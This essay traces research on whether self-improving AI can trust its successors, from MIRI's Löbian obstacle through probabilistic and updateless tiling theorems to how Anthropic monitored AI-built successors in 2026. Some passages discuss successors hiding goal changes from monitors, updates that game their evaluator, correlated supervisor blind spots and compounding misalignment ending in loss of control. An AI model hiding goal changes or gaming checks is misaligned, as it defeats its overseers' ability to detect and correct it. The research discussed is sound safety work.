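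Wang and colleagues do prove a link to the original Gödel machine. They show that a system that knew, for every agent, the score its best descendant would reach on average could accept and reject modifications just as a Gödel machine would. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that an agent's expected result on a task never depends on when it takes the test or on what happened before, and that proofs use no resources. The first assumption removes MIRI's question, because a successor has no goal of its own to lose if the goal is by definition a number that someone else calculates.

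Researchers could build a benchmark closer to the question. They could give a coding agent a standing rule, such as never to change a certain file, let it rewrite itself for a hundred generations while rewarding it for something else, and count how many generations still obey. Students could compete to raise that number. This benchmark would fit Hibbard's proposal that designers should estimate the probability of failure and minimize it where ethical properties are hard to prove. But the results would cover only the generations people had run and the situations they had thought to test, not the millionth AI in Fallenstein's example.

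## Does the problem arise for systems that learn?

MIRI thought tests were not enough because it expected a self-improving AI to need near certainty before each rewrite, and knew of no way to get it except proof. The machine-learning researchers who examined the work mostly doubted this. If they were right, the Löbian obstacle affects only machines that nobody is likely to build, and outsiders had a good reason not to work on the problem.

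### Christiano's agent with good judgement

Paul Christiano set out this doubt in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital. He had helped refine the original tiling results before he moved towards machine learning.

He imagines an agent A that shares our values and reasons as well as we do. For any quantity, empirical or mathematical, A's estimate of its expected value is as good as ours. A is thinking about an outcome that includes another agent, B, which might be a new AI that A could build or a later version of A.

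1. Let U be the utility function that A shares with us. The value of the outcome is the expected value of U if B exists.
2. This is one more quantity to estimate. A estimates it as well as we would, so A doesn't predictably rate B too high or too low.
3. If B also maximises U, then B's existence will tend to be good, and A will understand this.
4. A therefore gives B the right weight in its decisions without needing a special rule about successors.

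This argument doesn't use the soundness schema, because A doesn't have to accept in advance every proof that B might find. A only has to expect B to do well on the whole, and it can revise that expectation later.

Christiano concludes that AI developers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI. He also thinks they could safely leave it to a human-level AI, so he would rather work on other parts of AI safety.

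The argument assumes that A shares our values, which is what AI safety research is trying to achieve. That is fair in a reply to MIRI, which also starts with an agent that has good goals and asks whether it will keep them. The assumption about A's judgement is harder to accept. People have had little practice at telling whether a mind much cleverer than their own shares their goals. An AI no better at this than people could make a disastrous mistake and still fit Christiano's description of A.

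Christiano considers the objection that some standards of reasoning have to be right from the start. On this view, if the first AI lacks a pattern of reasoning that people accept, it will treat that pattern as a mistake and design successors that reject it too, so the gap could become permanent. Christiano doubts that a capable learner would get stuck like this, because a system that aims to make accurate predictions will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to them. It can learn the laws of arithmetic this way as well as the laws of nature. He thinks people likewise trust themselves because they have seen that they are often reliable, rather than because of an axiom to that effect.

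This is a good answer for reasoning that a system can check against results. It helps less with the first successor far more capable than anything before it, because the earlier results come from weaker systems.

### How many rewrites, and how much confidence

Benja Fallenstein wanted proofs even for AI that is not logical by nature. In the 2013 exchange with Jacob Steinhardt, Fallenstein asked him to imagine a copy of his own brain running on a computer. The copy tries to become superintelligent while preserving its values, which takes billions of mostly small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected one of two results. The copy might go ahead and end up with very different values, or stop working. Or it might consider how much confidence each change required, realise that ordinary reasoning could not provide it, and refuse most of the changes. The only way Fallenstein knew for the copy to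 continue safely was to use formally verified proofs.

Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but thought it too unreliable for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt believed there was probably some kind of reasoning that resembled ours, and so escaped the theorem, but was reliable enough for such an AI. Fallenstein could imagine this but thought it unlikely. If such reasoning did exist, AI developers would not find it by accident unless nearly every kind of reasoning was easy to make safe. MIRI's research was a way to look for something close to logic that would work.

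Christiano disputes the number of changes. Once AI systems do most of the design work, a few improvements make them much better designers. Ten improvements of 30% multiply efficiency by 1.3^10, or almost 14, and by then the improved systems have made the original designers' work obsolete. So he thinks the relevant number is in the tens at most. Developers could also combine small changes into batches. A developer that waits until its changes add up to a 30% improvement always works at no less than 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the speed it could have reached.

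The more times a system rewrites itself, the more reliable each rewrite must be. For a 99% chance that twenty rewrites all go well, each would need a failure rate of about one in 2,000, which is within the range of ordinary engineering. A billion rewrites would each need a failure rate of about one in 100 billion, which no testing programme could establish. Even for twenty rewrites, though, nobody knows how to measure the failure rate of something like a change of goals.

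Each 30% improvement may consist of thousands of smaller changes, so the number of changes seems to be large again. Christiano answers that related changes tend to fail together, so their risks don't simply add up, and that ordinary software also combines many small features. He also worries about only one rare kind of bug, which leaves a program behaving almost as intended but changes its goal and gives it a reason to hide the change. Earlier versions of the system could monitor their successors, and he thinks an unexpected situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several different supervisory systems at once.

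However, Christiano's count stops when the original designers' work becomes obsolete, while the series of successors continues, and each generation has to judge the next. If the first generation has a 1% chance of producing a successor with the wrong goals and each later generation halves that risk, the total risk stays below 2%, however long the series goes on. If the risk stays at 1% for every generation, the original goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems get better at checking successors faster than successors get harder to check. Christiano expected that they would, because an AI with human-level reasoning would also be good at engineering reliable systems. Neither he nor Fallenstein could test this at the time.

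### Self-reference in systems that don't use proofs

Soares had told Open Philanthropy's reviewers that self-referential constructions also affect systems that aren't based on logic. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) supports this claim by proving that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. An accurate system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume to be accurate, and a system with human-level reasoning can solve any problem that people can.

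One example is a program that asks an AI system whether the program will ever stop. If the system answers "it will run forever", the program stops. If the system gives any other answer or none, the program runs forever. An accurate system has to decline to answer, because either definite answer would be false. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can therefore conclude that the program runs forever, but the system can't say so without making it false.

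The result holds whether the system is a theorem prover or a neural network. The person is much like someone who trusts Peano arithmetic and so accepts a statement that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Developers can train a new version that handles the question about the old one, but someone can then write a program that queries the new version about itself. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* acknowledges that this is a worst-case result and that a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

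Moser and colleagues prove something similar about tests for updates. They show that no program can always tell real improvements from other changes. They also show that no program can always do the easier job of finding one real improvement from a source of proposed updates when there is one, even if it can read the code that produces the proposals. That code can propose an update that checks whether the search has chosen it, then works badly if it has and well if it hasn't. The proof is short, and they have formalised it in Lean. They compare such updates to a familiar practical fault, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure.

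These results show that self-reference limits learned systems as well as logical ones, but they concern questions and updates constructed to cause trouble. A test could fail on all of those and still be right about every update a developer would actually consider. The Löbian obstacle was much more damaging to its original target because it prevented an agent from approving even an identical copy of itself, a consequence that the theorems about learned systems do not have.

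Christiano also thinks self-reference is less of a problem for an agent that treats its own opinions as evidence. He gives the example of the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50%". If the agent learns that it gives this sentence a probability of 49%, it has learned that the sentence is true, so it starts believing it. The agent gives its earlier opinion a lot of weight, as it would a wise colleague's, but can still overturn it.

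This works if X is about the agent's earlier opinion. If X is about its current opinion, the difficulty remains. Raising the probability above 50% makes X false, and lowering it again makes X true, so the agent has no stable answer. The practical damage is small, though. A formal theory with a contradiction can prove everything, but an agent that can't settle on a probability for one strange sentence may still judge its successor sensibly.

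Christiano says it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what sort of framework could describe that knowledge. He agrees that reasoning about oneself might be a useful test case for theories of logical uncertainty, but he thinks studying it would require very different techniques from MIRI's. He also thinks that methods for giving an agent permission to build successors are unpromising unless they improve its predictions.

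Recent work that cites the older theory has moved in the same direction. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* accepts the Löbian obstacle as a limit on exact self-verification, then identifies a different gap in self-improving systems. They lack an accurate model of how they process information, make mistakes and respond to changes in themselves, and a better proof system would not provide one. Without such a model, a system cannot predict what a proposed change will do, and improvement by trial and error eventually levels off.

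### Dewey's estimates

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, estimated how likely MIRI's research programme on "highly reliable agent design" was to be useful. The programme aimed to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. It included Vingean reflection as well as logical uncertainty, decision theory and the question of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, so his estimates are not specific to tiling agents.

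Dewey gave about a 25% chance that such descriptions would apply to early advanced AI systems. He thought that if little other alignment research took place, a mature version of the research would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research that might do the same job, and thought this lower figure should guide funding decisions.

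Dewey doubted that the work would apply mainly because it lacked a precedent. He had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system, or design one that avoided it. The best-known description of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. He conceded that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough to apply such descriptions, and said that serious attempts would be very informative.

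Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence because it mostly combined ideas the field was already using. He offered better precedents, including Claude Shannon's and Alan Turing's basic theories, Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's work on causation. Theories like these help researchers choose the right tools and tell whether they are making progress. He also said he did not expect an advanced AI's code to need a literal proof of safety before it was worth running.

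His examples show that abstract theory can help engineers, but they are a better argument for research on logical uncertainty than for the waterfalls or model polymorphism. Practical systems have to deal with uncertain evidence, so a theory of probability describes something they need to do. Few of them need to act only on formal proofs, and Soares himself expected advanced AI not to be based on logic.

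Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. The systems that now help build their successors are neural networks trained on data, which makes this possibility less likely, at least for early advanced systems.

Dewey was also about 75% confident that it was more promising to train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. Such a system could do something very harmful only through a series of steps that people would each have endorsed. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Dewey admitted that this approach might be much harder for systems far more powerful than people, and that it might need parts of MIRI's research. A commenter worried that the approach seemed better only because fewer people had criticised it, and estimated that MIRI's approach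 had received at least ten times as much online discussion.

### Whether a lack of interest is evidence

Dewey treated other researchers' lack of interest as evidence in its own right. He expected a reasonable number of outside AI researchers to recognise good basic science, even in an unfamiliar style. He also thought they would be more interested in MIRI's work if it applied to systems like the ones they were building.

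Dewey considered whether people had stayed away for social reasons, since MIRI was outside the academic system and wrote about its work very differently from most academics. He accepted that this explained some of the lack of interest, but doubted it explained most of it. The reviewers Open Philanthropy had commissioned generally described the papers thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately, and some were impressed by Fallenstein and Kumar's. He would have expected more dismissive reviews from people reacting to MIRI's manner. He was more confident that the technical advisers' opinions came from technical knowledge and research taste, because he knew them better than he knew the external reviewers.

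He also noted that other subjects MIRI had proposed were doing well. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had published papers on how to specify what people value and on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that allows people to correct it or switch it off. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher there, had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

This comparison is strong evidence that MIRI's reputation is not the whole explanation, because the successful subjects were also associated with MIRI. It is weaker evidence that relevance made the difference, since corrigibility was also easier to start on. Researchers could study it in small models that needed little mathematical logic.

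Dewey gave one counterexample to his own rule. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance for philosophers, mostly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously. He had also seen no good objections to it. Yet it had far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication rather than to flaws in the work. He agreed that the same could in principle be true of MIRI's other research, but he had no comparable experts to vouch for it.

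The research on successors fits this counterexample better than Dewey's general verdict suggests. The one outside specialist who reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper thought highly of it, but nobody outside MIRI's circle continued the project. However, that reviewer was vouching for the paper's logic and software, whereas the philosophers Dewey talked to were judging whether MIRI had answered a question in their own field. No group of specialists had that kind of authority over tiling agents.

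Dewey lowered his estimate partly because few researchers supported the work, so the estimate can't serve as independent evidence that researchers ignored the work because it was irrelevant. His argument about the lack of precedents and his doubts about applying axioms to learned systems can serve as such evidence.

Counting outside advocates also misses people who joined MIRI. In another online discussion of Open Philanthropy's grants, someone suggested that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano. A reply listed eight other people from MIRI's research forum, including Stuart Armstrong and Vadim Kosoy. Three of the eight, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat, had joined MIRI since the 2016 grant. All three had shown strong interest in its research, but by 2017 their support no longer counted as outside support.

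Dewey thought the work was worth doing even with a 10% chance of success. Few other people would be doing it if it turned out to matter, so he wanted someone to fund enough research to find out. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

### How developers check successors in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, so these arguments can be compared with actual practice. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main figures from Anthropic's September follow-up, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it completed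 most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examines how much this was speeding Anthropic up. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. Staff told METR that AI contributed mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully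 autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic checks this work with tests, automated monitors and human reviewers. An automated version of Claude checks each proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and a monitor screened every action before an agent could carry it out. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what the agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

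None of these checks proves that the next model will behave well. Systems can therefore help build more capable successors without anyone first solving the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein expected a self-improving AI to rely on something like formal proof, which has not happened so far. The obstacle also arises only for an agent that decides by itself whether to approve its successor. At Anthropic, people still make that decision, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine a fixed outer program makes it. Demski lost interest in the proof-based approach, though he kept working on tiling.

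This supports Christiano and Dewey on proof. It doesn't show that the successors will keep good goals, because a developer can build a more capable model without knowing whether its goals are right. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in current models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. It adds that people might fail to build the tools needed to detect this.

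In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would risk showing other developers how to go faster.

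Christiano was right that the number of successive models would be small. One comparison in *When AI builds itself* covers nine, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Mythos Preview. But each new model now depends on an enormous number of actions by earlier ones, so his claim that many small changes don't add up to a large risk matters more.

His imagined agent judges everything as well as people do, but real systems are more uneven. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was far better than people when someone had fixed the goal and the test, but less reliable when it had to decide what was worth doing. One standard test asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model while still passing the same correctness checks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also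 studied decisions about what to do next in open-ended research. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Christiano's suggestion that people could delegate the problem to AI has been partly tested. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open question close to MIRI's, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model achieved when it learned from correct answers. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. They proposed and tested the methods themselves, but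 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. AI systems may thus be able to do much of the research on how to supervise successors, but these agents did not have to decide what counted as success, which MIRI's researchers had been unable to agree on for tiling.

During a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. In the research that AI systems led, the share was about 12%. Aditya Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company called these figures conservative, because it counted as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally.

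The hardest assumption to test is that different supervisors won't fail together. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, reviews it, and in several of the company's studies judges Claude's performance. People check some of this, but the company says that human review of code has become a bottleneck. If the models share a blind spot, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers. This is an empirical version of MIRI's question about why an agent should trust a successor that reasons as it does. Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. This is useful evidence about the reviewer, but it covers only bugs that eventually caused a visible problem, and a successor that had learned to hide a change in its goals might not cause one until much later.

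## The restart with probabilities instead of proofs

The later research on tiling, in which agents act on probabilities instead of proofs, helps test why outsiders stayed away. It needs little proof theory, its main researcher offers to mentor newcomers, and some of its open problems are small enough to state in a sentence. If heavy prerequisites and a lack of subproblems had been the main barriers, this work should have drawn more outsiders.

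### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Stuart Armstrong explained in April 2013 why a probabilistic agent might escape the obstacle. He replaced "T proves φ" with "the system gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a", where a is a small number, and went through the proof of Löb's theorem again.

Löb's proof breaks down at the condition □φ → □□φ. A system can reason about its own probabilities without contradiction only if it allows a small margin of error. If it gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a, it can be almost certain that this probability is at least 1 − a − b, where b is positive but can be arbitrarily small. The proof requires the final probability to match the one in the self-referential sentence L exactly, and the margin b prevents this.

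Armstrong also gave a direct counterexample. Let F be the false sentence 0 = 1.

1. The system proves that F is false, so it can prove that it gives "not F" a probability of at least 0.9.
2. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that it gives F a probability of at most 0.1.
3. It therefore proves "if I give F a probability of at least 0.5, then F is true", because the first half of that statement is false.
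4. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would have to prove F, which it has already refuted.

The statement in line 3 corresponds to "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which a consistent T cannot prove. So a probabilistic agent can rule out that it or an exact copy of it will come to believe a contradiction.

Armstrong did not describe an agent that could use this. He relied on a framework by Christiano and colleagues, who had shown that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. A month earlier, Yudkowsky had warned in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it. MIRI's researchers later developed reflective oracles, which let probabilistic agents reason about themselves. But as Demski notes in *Seeking Collaborators*, an agent with such an oracle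 can look up the result of any computation, including its successor's next decision. This makes the successor easy to trust, but the Vingean principle rules out that kind of access.

### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, supplied a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. A logical inductor acts as if it were running a market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for some sentences, and each price serves as the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The traders are efficient computer programs, and the inductor has to set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

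This requirement makes the inductor's beliefs consistent with one another. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the prices of the three outputs add up to 1.05. A trader can sell one share of each, pay out 1 when the answer becomes known, and keep 0.05. If such chances kept coming up, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the inductor must learn to make the three prices add up to about 1, even when it can't predict which output is right.

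The inductor also predicts that its later estimates will, on average, equal its present ones. If it priced a sentence at 0.6 now but predicted a price of 0.8 next month, traders could profit by buying now and selling later.

It also treats its later confidence as evidence. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least p. This can't hold exactly for every sentence. Let φ be "my later probability for this sentence will be below 1/2". If the inductor learned that its later probability would be 1/2 or more, it would know that φ was false and should give φ a probability of 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, explains that the property avoids this contradiction by giving the inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The later probability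 of φ can then be so close to 1/2 that the inductor can't tell which side it is on.

The inductor can defer to later beliefs that it can't yet predict, and its later self can know more than its present one. The soundness schema was supposed to make this kind of deference possible for the parent agent.

However, the guarantee applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one could completely ruin a logical inductor's beliefs on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor. The theorem therefore wouldn't protect an agent about to rewrite itself on that day. Trusting one's later decisions also requires more than trusting one's later beliefs.

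### Eisenstat's result and its limits

Sam Eisenstat of MIRI extended the work from beliefs to decisions in a restricted case. His agent is a logical inductor that chooses between two actions on every turn, forever. A known formula gives the utility of any infinite sequence of actions, and actions in the distant future make very little difference to the total. The agent considers letting another program, B, make its next k choices. Eisenstat showed that in the long run the agent expects to gain nothing by letting B choose.

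For two turns, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent always takes the action it rates highest, so it can't expect to gain by letting B choose for one turn.
2. If B chose on the first turn, the agent would prefer to choose for itself on the second, for the same reason.
3. The agent expects its later estimates to be right on average, so it already agrees with this. Letting B choose twice therefore looks no better than letting B choose once.
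4. By line 1, letting B choose once looks no better than not using B at all.

Repeating the argument covers any fixed number of turns. The argument assumes that the agent values "I will take some action" as highly as the best particular action available, even after B has made several of its choices. This assumption came up again in 2025.

A follow-up from 2018, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, goes back over nine obstacles to a more general result. The most serious are these:

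- The agent can compare itself only with programs whose choices it can work out in advance. This excludes any successor as clever as itself.
- It gets no feedback on actions it doesn't take, and it has little experience of rewriting its own code.
- If it is going to forget something, its later opinion may be worse than its present one.
- Some environments penalise whatever an agent of its kind chooses, which gives it a good reason to become a different kind of agent.
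- Small doubts about each step add up. A person may believe that steady swimming would get them to a distant island, but stay on shore because they don't trust themselves to keep swimming.

The follow-up tries to avoid several of these obstacles by looking only one step ahead. The agent chooses an action together with the program that will choose next. If it can compute what another program would do, it can copy that action without switching to that program. If it can't, it may have a reason to switch. For example, an agent that wants a reward for a dance but only half remembers the steps would do better to switch to a program that knows them.

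The attempt also exposed a conflict between the proof and the agent's need to experiment. The proof no longer holds for an agent that occasionally acts at random, because its later self won't always take the action it rates highest. But without experimenting, the agent has no sound basis for estimating what its untried actions would do.

Replacing proofs with probabilities had not made the work easy to follow. In the discussion, two readers asked for the theorem to be stated before its proof. One of them knew logical induction well enough to dispute an assumption about it, but could not understand another assumption from the formula and needed it explained in words. The follow-up's author later became less confident in the disputed assumption.

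### The theorem in *Understanding Trust*

Demski and colleagues published more complete results in March 2025. They say one agent trusts another if it would not change the other's decisions even if it could. This broad definition covers both whether a person should rely on an AI system and whether an AI system will let people correct it. These problems are easier to recognise as important than the problem of a logical agent that can't approve its own copy.

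Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its latest observations, so it judges its options by the beliefs it started with. Agents that follow more common decision theories sometimes want to bind their later selves, for example to carry out a threat even when doing so would hurt them, and so have a reason to modify themselves.

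In one version of the theory, the agent uses a single calculation to choose what it will do in every possible situation. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, provided the environment rewards only what it does, not how it thinks. But they find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes all its choices at the start and so has no later decisions to trust.

They therefore concentrate on an earlier version, in which the agent considers one situation at a time. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses red the other time is more than two-thirds, red has the higher expected payoff. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting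 itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude cases like this.

Theorem 3, the main result, has five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modification fixes the agent's action in exactly one other situation, and the action it fixes is not another self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modification is worth the same as only pretending to make it and then taking the action it would have fixed.
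- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will take whichever action it rates highest, though it may not know which action that is.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action it rates highest in the other situation is also its part of the best pair of actions for the two situations.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects "I will do my part of the best pair" to be worth at least as much as the best particular pair. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)

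Let m be a self-modification the agent could make now, and let b be the action it would fix in the other situation. An ordinary action is one that doesn't modify the agent. The proof compares expected utilities:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, making the modification m is worth the same as pretending to make it now and doing b in the other situation.
2. Pretending is an ordinary action, so this is worth no more than the best ordinary action now together with b.
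3. That is worth no more than the best pair, which consists of an ordinary action now and any action in the other situation.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now together with "whichever action belongs to the best pair".
5. By Action Coordination, "whichever action belongs to the best pair" can be replaced with "whichever action I rate highest in that situation".
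6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows it will take the action it rates highest there, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

The modification m is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do in the other situation, as the Vingean principle requires. It also doesn't need Löb's theorem or a soundness schema.

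Demski and colleagues admit that Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Without it, an agent can have a reason to modify itself. Suppose the agent rates two later actions at 8 and 5, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its later calculation will pick the worse one. Leaving the choice to its later self is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7, while committing to the better action now is worth 8. The assumption rules out the kind of doubt about one's own later reasoning that made self-trust a problem.

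They also describe what a more realistic theorem would need. One difficulty is that an updateless agent relies on the beliefs it started with, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Such an agent should use what it has worked out since, except where committing in advance would have been better.

They illustrate this with a bet. A reliable predictor flips a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin may be biased, and the agent first sees some test flips. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the test flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody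 yet knows how to make a logical inductor treat the results of its own thinking this way.

Another difficulty is that a thinking agent's "observations" include all its current beliefs, and a sentence listing all its current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has yet assigned a probability to. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Eisenstat that deals with this, and conjecture that it would lead to a better theorem if the agent's beliefs met a few further conditions.

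### Who joined

Demski had posted *Seeking Collaborators* in November 2024 to recruit people through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling before and still did. He thought this was partly because the results were a long way from practical use and many researchers expected powerful AI soon. In the comments, he explained that he had given up the proof-based approach because he thought probabilistic results could be strong enough and needed fewer suspicious-looking solutions.

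Demski asked for much less background than Soares's old reading list covered. Applicants for a 2026 fellowship with him through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers, must be able to read and write proofs and know some probability and expected utility theory. Familiarity with updateless decision theory and logical induction is preferred but not required. According to the fellowship page, a good fit depends on philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, since someone with only the mathematics might not see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. In 2024 Demski had said that several of his concrete subgoals needed less philosophy, because people could treat them as mathematics problems.

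One commenter proposed something closer to a benchmark. Researchers would start with a program that plays a simple game such as tic-tac-toe perfectly, introduce a small fault, and let the program modify itself. It should change itself back into the original, which is better at the same goal. Once a method worked for small faults, researchers could try larger ones. Nobody appears to have built this test.

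Demski took on four mentees in spring 2025: Norman Hsia, Hanna Gábor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov. Hsia and Rapoport became his co-authors on *Understanding Trust*, which he had mostly drafted in 2024. A few other people came to the weekly meetings, which continued after the programme ended. This was a good response for one researcher with little money, but their work with him, like that of MIRI's earlier recruits, does not count as outside work.

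Demski's sequel, *Communication & Trust*, followed in September 2025. The earlier theorem treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as intended. In the sequel, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's later reasoning, which is more realistic. Demski called the sequel an incremental improvement. In his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), he traces the paper to a conference talk at Carnegie Mellon University, after which Garrabrant suggested letting different instances of the agent communicate, another contribution from MIRI's old circle. Demski also used the project to test how much the AI model Claude 4 could help fill in a proof. His first sketch of the argument was wrong, and he restarted the formal version several times.

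In January 2026 Demski said that grants and donations had paid for his work in 2025 and would cover 2026, and that he would mentor again that summer. By then he had placed much of his hope in Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which might help describe agents whose basic categories change as they learn. While planning his next tiling theorem, he also kept returning to the fact that some friends were not convinced by updateless decision theory. The restart had replaced one specialised subject with another. Updateless decision theory takes less study than provability logic but, unlike Löb's theorem, it is disputed among researchers.

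### A proof-based result by James Payor

Some work still used proofs. In May 2025 James Payor posted *Working through a small tiling result*, which uses a simple puzzle. Someone asks a program either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors it starts.

The obvious design accepts a successor only after proving that every chain starting with that successor will accept the chocolate. Because of the Löbian obstacle, a program with this design can't approve its own copy. Payor changes the requirement. He calls a program good if it accepts the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good. His program accepts a successor whenever it finds such a proof. Its design directly satisfies both conditions for being good, so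 it can accept an exact copy of itself.

The program shows only that its successors will always come with proofs. To conclude that they will accept the chocolate, someone has to trust the proofs. Payor also found that the program rejects a harmless successor, one that acts on a proof that a proof exists. He noted that the basic idea was 13 years old.

In the comments, a reader suggested accepting a small chance of failure at each generation, as long as the total risk stayed low. Payor replied that he expected anything that worked with probabilities to work in logic too, once researchers found the missing pieces. He also asked why anyone should trust the probabilities. Logical inductors become reliable eventually, but they may first make any finite number of bad mistakes.

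Payor was already known in this area. Demski had written that he hoped to use Payor's Lemma, an alternative to Löb's theorem, in work on cooperation. This result is therefore better evidence that Demski was not working entirely alone than that outsiders had taken up the problem.

### An extension from outside

The clearest outside response is *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned paper that was online by June 2026. The site's owner, Ed, says he researches alignment and quantitative finance and is studying for a PhD in mathematics. He lists a "cyclic ablation paper" among his projects. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) describes repeated attempts to remove deceptive behaviour from a small language model, but the behaviour returned each time. Its only author is Eduard Kapelko, so he is very probably Ed and the tiling paper's author.

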